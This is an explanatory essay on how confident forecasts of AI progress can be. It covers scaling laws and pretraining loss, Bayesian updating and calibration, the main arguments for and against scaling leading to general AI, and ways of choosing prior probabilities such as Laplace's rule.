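# Justifying and testing confidence in predictions of AI progress

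## The scaling debate and the meaning of confidence

Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers scale two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Since about 2020, researchers, investors and officials have argued over whether scaling will lead to general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many on both sides are very sure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when general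 AI will come, so the data alone cannot explain their confidence.

Some older arguments in this debate rest on limits that no longer hold. By December 2026, AI systems do original mathematics and large engineering jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists recent examples: a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time; a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs; the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Work at this level can still take a lot of money and compute. People still dispute whether it amounts to general AI, or soon will.

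### Loss and the scaling law

The firmest evidence in the debate concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester records the probability of "really", then does the same for "like" and "chocolate". Suppose those probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. Their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the average, about 2.0, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raising e to the power 2.0 gives the perplexity, about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero,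 but no model can achieve this on real text because people do not write predictably enough.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a power law. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain them, and noted that the loss must eventually level off because language has some randomness that no model can predict.

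Later formulas build that levelling-off in:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with it. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A sets the size of the loss above E, and α, a positive number, sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows. Researchers train many models at each compute budget, keep only the lowest loss at each, and fit the formula to those points. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes this procedure.

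Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made the best-known fit of this kind from more than 400 models. They estimated the loss floor at 1.69, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) derives an exponent α of about 0.154 from their numbers. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, using ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about ninety times the compute. The loss falls slowly but regularly, and the regularity makes people confident. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

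Early scaling curves fit well over many orders of magnitude, but the advice drawn from them led the field towards models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They traced much of the difference to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for all its runs, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. To test their own advice, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and compared it with Gopher, which had used the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Their fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher,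 and Chinchilla did predict text better.

Confidence in a scaling law should also depend on how far it is extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best amount of training data for a given model size in several ways. Two of their methods gave similar estimates for a model of 400 million parameters (7.7 and 9.2 billion tokens), but differed more than threefold for a model of a trillion parameters (26.5 and 94.1 trillion tokens). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

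### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "scaling leads to general AI" contains at least four claims, and a strong argument for one may provide almost no support for another.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss claim | Pretraining loss will keep falling as developers scale | Losses of new, larger models, set against a curve fitted beforehand |
| Abilities claim | Lower loss will bring new abilities | Results on tasks, for models whose loss is known |
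| General-AI claim | Those abilities will add up to general AI | Performance across the whole range of intellectual work, under a stated definition |
| Date claim | This will happen by a given date | Growth in compute, spending and efficiency, on top of everything above |

The loss claim has the best evidence, and recent news also supports it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

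The claim about abilities needs a further step, which is that lower loss improves performance on tasks people care about. Kaplan and colleagues left this open, and noted that abilities can change abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. Lower loss has generally brought better performance. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Yet Gopher did better in four of the subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 37 percent to Chinchilla's 32. A forecaster who knows a future model's loss can therefore say that it will probably be more able, but much less about what it will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, went further in a remark about OpenAI's loss figures, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He said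 that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Models can also become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of that second stage, as Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it alone to set limits.

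A person can accept that loss will keep falling and that each new model will do things the last one could not, yet still deny that scaling will lead to general AI. *The scaling hypothesis*, a personal research note, describes people who expect scaling to keep producing gains but think that general AI requires a different architecture or training objective. Their view is consistent because the loss curve measures how well a model predicts text, while their doubt concerns some faculty that better prediction might never supply. Another point on the loss curve therefore cannot settle the question. Better evidence would come from tasks that the doubters say require the missing faculty, provided they name those tasks before the models attempt them.

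Forecasts of general AI also depend on how the term is defined, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues define general AI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people do. Other definitions are stricter. In one large survey of AI researchers that the RAND team discusses, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116.

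The date claim also depends on economics. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of "effective" compute into three factors: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Each factor could slow for its own reasons. For example, investors could lose patience and slow their spending on hardware, even if what a given amount of compute can do stayed the same. The team also considers the growth of compute easier to forecast than its conversion into ability.

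An example shows why the split matters. A forecaster might give the loss claim 95 percent, the abilities claim 90 percent if the loss claim is true, the general-AI claim 50 percent if both of those are true, and the date claim 40 percent if all three are. The probability that all four are true is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 17 percent. This forecaster can sound like an enthusiast when discussing loss curves and a sceptic when discussing dates, without changing any beliefs. The total probability of general AI by that date would be higher than 17 percent, because it could also arrive through reinforcement learning without any improvement in pretraining loss, or through a new method.

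### Degrees of belief and how evidence moves them

The percentages in that sum are degrees of belief rather than frequencies, since nobody can rerun history to count how often general AI arrives by a given date. A probability of 40 percent expresses how strongly a person expects the event. One way to define it precisely is that the person would consider 40 dollars a fair price for a bet that pays 100 dollars if the event happens.

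Such beliefs ought to respond to evidence, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the response. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50 percent is odds of 1 and 75 percent is odds of 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true.

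Suppose that either loss will stay on its fitted curve for the next tenfold increase in compute, or the curve is about to flatten. A developer trains a somewhat larger model, and its loss lands on the curve. If this result had a probability of 90 percent if the trend will hold and 30 percent if it is about to flatten, the likelihood ratio is 3. A forecaster who began at 50 percent confidence that the trend will hold moves from odds of 1 to odds of 3, which is 75 percent. A colleague who began at 10 percent moves from odds of 1/9 to odds of 1/3, which is 25 percent. Both saw the same result, agreed on how strongly it favors the trend and reasoned correctly, but their estimates still differ by 50 percentage points. Different priors, and too little evidence to overwhelm them, could explain part of the disagreement that Sarma and colleagues describe.

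The same result is weak evidence that scaling will produce general AI. A loss on the predicted curve is about as likely if scaling will produce general AI as if some ingredient is missing, perhaps 90 percent against 85. With those figures, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a forecaster who began at 50 percent should move to about 51. An observation can therefore be strong evidence for the loss claim and almost no evidence for the general-AI claim, which is the one people care about. Anyone who treats each good loss figure as new confirmation of general AI, or a disappointing one as a refutation, is using the likelihood ratio for the loss claim instead of the one for the general-AI claim.

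Bayes's rule keeps a person's beliefs consistent with one another but doesn't guarantee that they match the world. We can check that by measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such predictions come true. If a forecaster gives 90 percent to each of twenty claims, about eighteen should come true; if only twelve do, the forecaster was too sure. A single outcome is weak evidence either way, since a well-calibrated person's 90 percent predictions fail one time in ten. Good calibration doesn't prove insight, because someone who answers "50 percent" to every coin toss will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about how the next one will land.

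Calibration is hard to check for forecasts of general AI, which arrives at most once under any one definition. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts, which are needed to measure calibration, among the main weaknesses of the field. A forecaster can build a record on nearer questions, such as next year's test scores, but forecasting those well may not mean forecasting the next twenty years well.

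### High probability and good support

People use the word "confident" to mean either that they assign a high probability to something or that they have a lot of evidence for the probability they assign. Suppose two people each predict whether a machine will work on its next trial. One has seen it succeed in eight out of eight trials, and the other in 899 out of 998. If both begin by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the standard formula, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), gives both of them exactly 90 percent. If the machine then fails, the first person's probability drops to 82 percent, while the second's drops only to 89.9 percent because it is based on far more trials.

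Confidence can be well or poorly supported on either side of the scaling debate. OpenAI based its prediction of GPT-4's loss on a formula fitted to many smaller models. Forecasts of general AI have no comparable support, because no one has ever observed a scaling trend continue all the way to general AI. This applies equally to a 90 percent probability that general AI will arrive by 2035 and a 90 percent probability that it won't, though either forecaster may turn out to be right. A 50 percent forecast can also be poorly supported, since it may come from years of weighing conflicting evidence or from never having looked at any. One practical test is to ask the forecaster which observation in the coming year would change the number, and by how much. If one disappointing model would lower a forecast from 90 percent to 60, it has much less support than the original figure suggests. If nothing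 would change it, the forecaster may have a great deal of evidence or a prior so extreme that evidence barely counts, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

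## The reasons people give for their confidence

People in the scaling debate repeatedly give six kinds of reason, and both sides use nearly all of them. These reasons support different claims among the four, and most rest on an unstated assumption.

| Kind of reason | Claim it bears on most | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Loss claim | Whatever drives the trend will persist | Data, money or electricity runs short, or the measure stops tracking the ability people care about |
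| Past successes and failed predictions | Abilities claim | The next case will resemble the earlier ones | People pick the cases that suit them |
| Theory of learning | General-AI claim | A limit or possibility in principle also matters in practice | The theory leaves out cost, or a way around the limit |
| Brains and evolution | General-AI claim | Machines and brains gain from size in similar ways | Some other difference explains human intelligence |
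| Inside knowledge at laboratories | Abilities and date claims | Insiders would sound less sure if their results were poor | Insiders have money and reputation at stake, and outsiders can't check |
| Deference to experts or peers | Any of the four, most often the date claim | The group has relevant skill, and its members judge separately | Members copy one another, or the choice of group decides the answer |

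### The case for scaling

Gwern, a pseudonymous researcher, set out the case for scaling in *The scaling hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That language model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern had suspected that the scaling curves were starting to bend, but GPT-3's loss followed the same power law as much smaller models. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

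Gwern then extended the curve to a hypothetical successor. The fitted formula was L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives 1.24, a fall of 28 percent. Gwern compared this with a fall of about 50 percent between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but that figure mixes units, because it uses a GPT-2 loss of 3.3, measured with base-2 logarithms, while the formula uses natural logarithms. On the formula's scale, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, and the fall was about 25 percent. The correction helps the argument, since the next thousandfold increase would then bring a proportional drop as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But the formula has no loss floor, so its predictions must become too optimistic at some point. Gwern wrote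 that nobody knew what abilities the next drop would bring.

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents a later version of the trend argument through a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer notes that performance has improved steadily as compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, and expects the same over the next eight. The Believer also argues that money won't stop this soon, because GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and developers could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 before spending one percent of world GDP. To support the claim that the trend will last, the Believer points to Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of components on a chip, which engineers kept going each time a new obstacle seemed to end it. Moore's law shows that a trend can continue despite many predictions of its end,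 but it is weak evidence about trends in general because it became the standard example only after it had lasted for decades.

A second reason for confidence comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that exploit more computation are ultimately the most effective. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, points to chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features designed by hand. Sutton argues that researchers plan as though the cost of computation were constant,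 when it is falling exponentially. Building in human knowledge therefore helps over the length of a typical project but later holds the field back.

All four examples are successes, and a fair count would include problems on which more computation achieved little. Patel makes a similar point about technology in general, naming fusion power, flying cars and nanotechnology as things that are possible in theory but have proved hard to achieve in practice. The record also doesn't show which method will win next. Many people cite Sutton's essay in support of larger language models, but Sutton doubts that approach. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton grants that language models use enormous computation, but adds that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance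 of his lesson. Patel replies that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agrees that this is possible in principle, but says that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

Advocates of scaling also cite their critics' mistakes. Gwern recalls that between 2014 and 2016 eminent researchers routinely predicted that deep learning would fail, and that few later admitted they were wrong. By contrast, the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the brains of lizards and mice in the 2010s and of people in the 2020s. Patel adds that critics can explain GPT-4's performance as that of a vast lookup table, but that none of them offered this explanation beforehand. The complaint is fair, although a critic's wrong forecast is evidence against their theory only if the theory implied that forecast.

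Gwern's own forecasts have a mixed record, which is unusually easy to check because Gwern later added notes to them. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern correctly expected neural networks to take over much of the analysis of tabular data, where older methods had long dominated. A prediction that the largest vision models would become robust to deliberately misleading images remained unproven in 2025. Gwern considers the most important error to be the belief that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's success made them rush to do so. The 2020 essay had similarly called it unlikely that many organisations would join an arms race over scaling. Both errors underestimated how quickly companies would act, so a forecaster who is right about the technical trend can still get the dates wrong.

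The theoretical argument for scaling, which Gwern calls the pretraining thesis, starts from what a model must know to predict text. Gwern measures error in bits per character, a version of loss that uses base-2 logarithms and counts characters instead of tokens. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3, and by about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman named earlier in the text, instead of guessing, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and argues that the small remaining gap contains most of what we call intelligence, such as keeping track of who is alive,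 what a freezer does to ice cream, or what a schemer at a dinner party believes about the other guests.

On this view, memorising can't close that gap because there are too many cases. A small model may store examples of addition, but the internet contains far more sums than it can store. At some point, a general procedure for adding numbers becomes the most efficient way to predict them all.

Gwern admits to having found the thesis logically sound but unconvincing before GPT-3. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Patel's Skeptic also objects that by 2023 language models already predicted the next token better than people do, yet GPT-4 was plainly not general AI. Gwern's condition was stricter because it required a model to predict *every* string as well as a person would. Average loss doesn't separate knowledge from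 reasoning, so a model can beat people on average by knowing more names and dates while doing worse in the rare places where the next word depends on reasoning.

Some people use an analogy with brains to argue that scaling up models could make them general. Gwern sees powerful networks as scaled-up versions of weak ones, much as the human brain resembles a scaled-up primate brain. Patel's Believer draws on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its mass. In rodents and insectivores, larger brains have far fewer neurons than their mass would suggest. Primate brains may thus have a design that scales unusually well, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, scales better than older designs. This makes it more plausible that increasing size alone can greatly improve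 what one design can do. The analogy doesn't show when general models would arrive, and attempts to estimate a date from the brain's computing power ("biological anchors") use estimates that, as Sarma and colleagues note, differ by orders of magnitude. Critics can also use the comparison, because a child needs far less data than a language model. The Believer answers that evolution has already done much of the child's training and stored the result in the genome, but nobody has measured how much of the difference this explains.

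Put together, the theoretical argument runs as follows:

1. Predicting human text as well as possible requires a grasp of what the text is about. (Assumed, on theoretical grounds.)
2. Loss falls regularly as compute grows. (Observed, over the range that developers have tested.)
3. As loss falls, models gain reasoning abilities as well as facts. (Observed in part.)
4. Developers can obtain enough compute and data to continue to human level. (Assumed.)
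5. A model that predicts text that well can do most intellectual work. (Assumed.)

Conclusion: scaling leads to general AI.

Events since 2020 have strengthened the second and third premises. Loss has kept falling, and the original proofs and large software projects of 2026 go well beyond recalling facts. But pretraining alone didn't produce them, because developers added reinforcement learning. The fifth premise looks weaker for the same reason. If better text prediction were enough, models that already beat people at it would have needed much less further training to do useful work. The fourth premise, which the critics of 2023 focused on, remains open.

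### The case against scaling

Patel's Skeptic first argues that there is too little text to train on. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper that passes for a human's would need 10^35 training operations and about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. If parameters grow in step with data, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, that increase in data would also require ten billion times the compute. The Skeptic accepts that better algorithms and repeated use of the same text might shrink the gap several-fold, but says they wouldn't close it.

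The Skeptic extrapolated from text prediction alone, and the resulting estimate has held up poorly. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold to sixfold a year, or roughly 60 to 220 times over three years. Yet by 2026 AI systems were doing original mathematics.

The Skeptic argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning could bring out abilities a model already had, but that nobody had shown it could add new ones. The Believer described how it might. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred, training can reward that attempt, so that the success rate rises to ten in a hundred and then to ninety, and the model then moves on to harder problems. This can work even if the model judges its own work imperfectly, as long as it is better at checking reasoning than at producing it. The Skeptic's premise has since weakened a great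 deal. By Lorica's account, much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. An outside observer can't always tell a new ability from one that was present but almost never showed itself, though the difference may not matter to someone who wants the work done.

A third objection is that the tests reward memorization. The Skeptic drew random questions from MMLU, an exam-style test, and found that a search engine would answer most of them immediately. On SWE-bench, which asks models to complete real changes to software, GPT-4 scored 1.7 percent and Claude 2 scored 4.8 percent. The Skeptic took these scores as a sign that language models could not handle long tasks. Here too, the observation was correct but the forecast drawn from it was wrong. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Sarma and colleagues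 cite an estimate from the evaluation group METR that by December 2025 one leading model had a time horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks, at a 50 percent success rate.

The Skeptic's most durable argument is that a model may be poor at acquiring new knowledge even if it already contains a lot. The training process, not the model, compresses an enormous amount of text into the model's parameters. Similarly, knowing relativity doesn't make someone as good as Einstein at discovering it. A child who is told that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a model must be trained on the idea many times in many contexts.

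Yarrow Bouchard builds a whole case on this point in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), and puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000. It can be set out like this:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from very little new data. (Assumed, as a definition.)
2. Current AI needs thousands of times more experience than a person to learn the same thing. (Observed in one game, assumed elsewhere.)
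3. Current AI barely generalises beyond its training data; no language model has had a correct new idea in any field. (Offered as an observation in November 2025.)
4. More compute and data can't make up for these weaknesses. (Assumed, with some calculations in support.)
5. Nobody will discover a sufficiently better way of learning before the end of 2032. (Assumed.)

Conclusion: general AI is extremely unlikely by then.

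The figure behind the second premise comes from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to 23 years of play and gives a ratio of about 2,600. The gap is real, but one game-playing program is a narrow basis for a ratio that Bouchard applies to AI in general, and the human figure leaves out evolution.

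Later events have refuted the third premise as Bouchard stated it. Bouchard had doubted that even a millionfold increase in scale would produce a first correct and novel idea, but within about a year AI systems had proved new theorems. These proofs do not refute the first two premises, because a system can discover a proof and still learn slowly from new experience. They count even less against Sutton's doubts. When Patel raised AI's success in mathematics with him in 2025, Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

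In defence of the fourth premise, Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take a million data centres and five times the world's yearly electricity. Bouchard's figures imply that each further step is a millionfold increase. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would amount to a millionfold increase in six years. Most of that growth comes from better algorithms and cheaper hardware, which don't require more data centres. The calculation therefore rules out such an increase only if efficiency stays where it is, though the growth could stop, and gains in pretraining may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

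Bouchard's point about missing data is harder to answer in this way. Because of privacy, almost no recordings of psychotherapy exist for a model to study. There are also almost no recordings of private negotiations or of people using obscure factory tools. Bouchard also thinks AI can't learn from video the way it learns from text. But a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need little of this data, so the force of Bouchard's point depends largely on the fifth premise.

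That premise has the least support. On video, Bouchard says that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve the problem, and denies claiming that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely. Such uncertainty doesn't justify a probability below one in a thousand. Multiplying the chances of overcoming the five obstacles Bouchard lists doesn't justify it either, because the obstacles are closely related. If each had a 25 percent chance of being overcome by 2032, given that the others had been, the chance of overcoming all five would be 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000. But faster learning would ease the shortage of data, the demand for electricity and the trouble with changing situations at once, so after the first obstacle had been overcome, the chances for the rest would be much higher than 25 percent.

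Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses the same step more generally. Even if language models can never become general AI and a new paradigm is necessary, it doesn't follow that general AI is far away, because that depends on how much has to be new. The essay lists the main discoveries on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last three gaps are seven, five and two years. The shrinking gaps prove little, because any such list gives recent steps more prominence, but they make it hard to assume that needing a new idea means waiting decades.

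### Insiders, experts and peers

At the end of his dialogue, Patel puts a 70 percent chance on reaching general AI by 2040 through a combination of scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and a 30 percent chance on the Skeptic being right that language models and anything like them will fail. These add up to 100 percent, so they exclude the possibility that language models succeed later, say in 2045. He says that laboratories publish little of their research, and he assumes that what he doesn't know would make his dates earlier.

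His Believer relies on the same hidden knowledge. Almost all the researchers Patel had spoken to at large laboratories were confident that models could learn from their own output, but confidentiality kept them from explaining why. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a shortage of data would probably not block progress. The Skeptic dismisses such confidence as coming from people with an emotional or financial interest in success. The insiders turned out to be largely right about training data, but someone hearing them in 2023 still had to consider how confident they would have sounded if the work had been going badly. If 90 percent of them would be confident when a method is about to work and 60 percent when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a forecaster's probability that the method will work from 50 percent to 60.

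Corporate spending raises the same problem. The largest technology firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so they have more at stake than someone who only states an opinion. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often those investing the most, so their forecasts and investments aren't independent evidence. A firm may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, without believing that general AI is close. Insiders also disagree. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

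Gwern argues that academic experts would make the same public statements about AI whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false, so their statements are not evidence either way. This amounts to giving their statements a likelihood ratio of 1. That is too harsh as a general rule, because experts have changed their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey, the median date by which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Such a large shift in so short a time also suggests that the earlier median had little basis.

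Bouchard refuses to defer to people who expect general AI soon, and regards any urge to raise the 1-in-1,000 estimate for 2032 as a wish to conform to them. Yet Bouchard also remarks that this forecast looks less extreme beside those of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), whose median dates fall after 2045. Such a median means only that the group puts at least half of the probability after that year. The group could still see a 10 or 20 percent chance by 2032, which is at least a hundred times Bouchard's figure.

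Experts disagree about the underlying question, which makes it harder to defer to them. Sarma and colleagues split that question in two in a 2026 review, which was largely drafted by language models under human direction. They ask whether scaling will continue to bring gains, and whether those gains will be enough for general AI. "Scaling maximalists" answer yes to both and expect general AI by the early 2030s; the review counts Amodei among them. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is part of the way to general AI but needs important new ideas. The more hopeful among them expect general AI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the more sceptical in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, belongs to this group because he thinks language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. A third group, the "economic skeptics", may agree with the maximalists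 about the technology but expect it to change the economy slowly.

The review gives no figures for how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't side with the majority. It reports that both main camps expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, but disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to tasks unlike those in the training data. In the strongest version of the sceptical view, current systems fall short of general AI and can't invent the architecture that would reach it, because that takes a creative leap. The mathematics of 2026 makes this view harder to maintain, since some of those proofs needed original ideas. But a program can check a proof quickly and cheaply, while researchers may have to complete an expensive training run to find out how good a new architecture is.

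## Choosing a starting probability

Bayes's rule requires a starting probability, or prior, but doesn't supply one. Forecasters of general AI have three main ways to find one, and in each, a single debatable choice can determine the result. They can check how often comparable technologies have arrived, which ties the number to real history. They can count the years in which people have tried to build general AI and failed, which requires almost no knowledge of the subject. Or they can estimate what resources general AI would need and when developers could afford them, which uses data on how AI improves.

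### Reference classes and the "outside view"

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. To predict when a builder will finish a house, for example, a forecaster can look up how late the builder's last twenty houses were. Psychologists call this the outside view. A forecaster who reasons from the details of the case, such as the plan for this house, is taking the inside view. The outside view is often more accurate because the record of past jobs includes delays that nobody foresaw and that a plan would leave out.

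There are no earlier general AIs from which to calculate a starting probability. In 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because no past situation is similar enough. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), arguing that useful comparisons don't need such close matches. He suggested looking at past predictions of events that the predictor considered unlike anything before. Yudkowsky replied that no list of such predictions exists, so each forecaster would have to compile one, and would probably remember the successes or the failures depending on the conclusion they favored. These predictions could still give a usable starting probability if somebody gathered them without knowing which had come true.

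People have since come to use "outside view" for much more than reference classes. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists other uses of the term: extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods by intuition, shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Studies of forecasting support using reference classes in some circumstances, but saying "on the outside view, this is unlikely" can make a gut feeling seem to have the same support. Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the term and name the method they used.

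Later reviewers of the post wanted to keep the term. One pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and preferred to ask what a speaker means by the term. Another saw a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder rule sensible but stood by the stronger one, because there was no good evidence that what the methods have in common makes them reliable. Both rules lead to the same useful questions about which class the forecaster used and why.

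### Counting years without success

A forecaster who can't find good precedents can count failures instead. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer was the formula used earlier for a machine's next trial, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applies this rule to general AI, treating each year of research as a trial.

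After n years without success, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year fails too, the chance that the following one also fails is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied over m years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Therefore:

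chance of success within m years = m/(n + m + 1)

In his report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson counted 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020. The formula then gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20 percent, for the 16 years to 2036.

Forecasters who use the same rule and agree that general AI hasn't arrived can still get very different probabilities for the ten years from the end of 2026, depending on when they start counting. AI became a research field in 1956, so counting from then gives 70 failures and a chance of 10/81, or 12 percent. Someone who thinks earlier methods had little to do with today's could instead start in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition. That gives 14 failures and a chance of 10/25, or 40 percent. Starting in 2020, the year of GPT-3, gives 6 failures and a chance of 10/17, or 59 percent. Under this rule, the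 chance of success reaches 50 percent when the run of failures would have about doubled in length, which is 2097 for the 1956 start and 2033 for the 2020 start.

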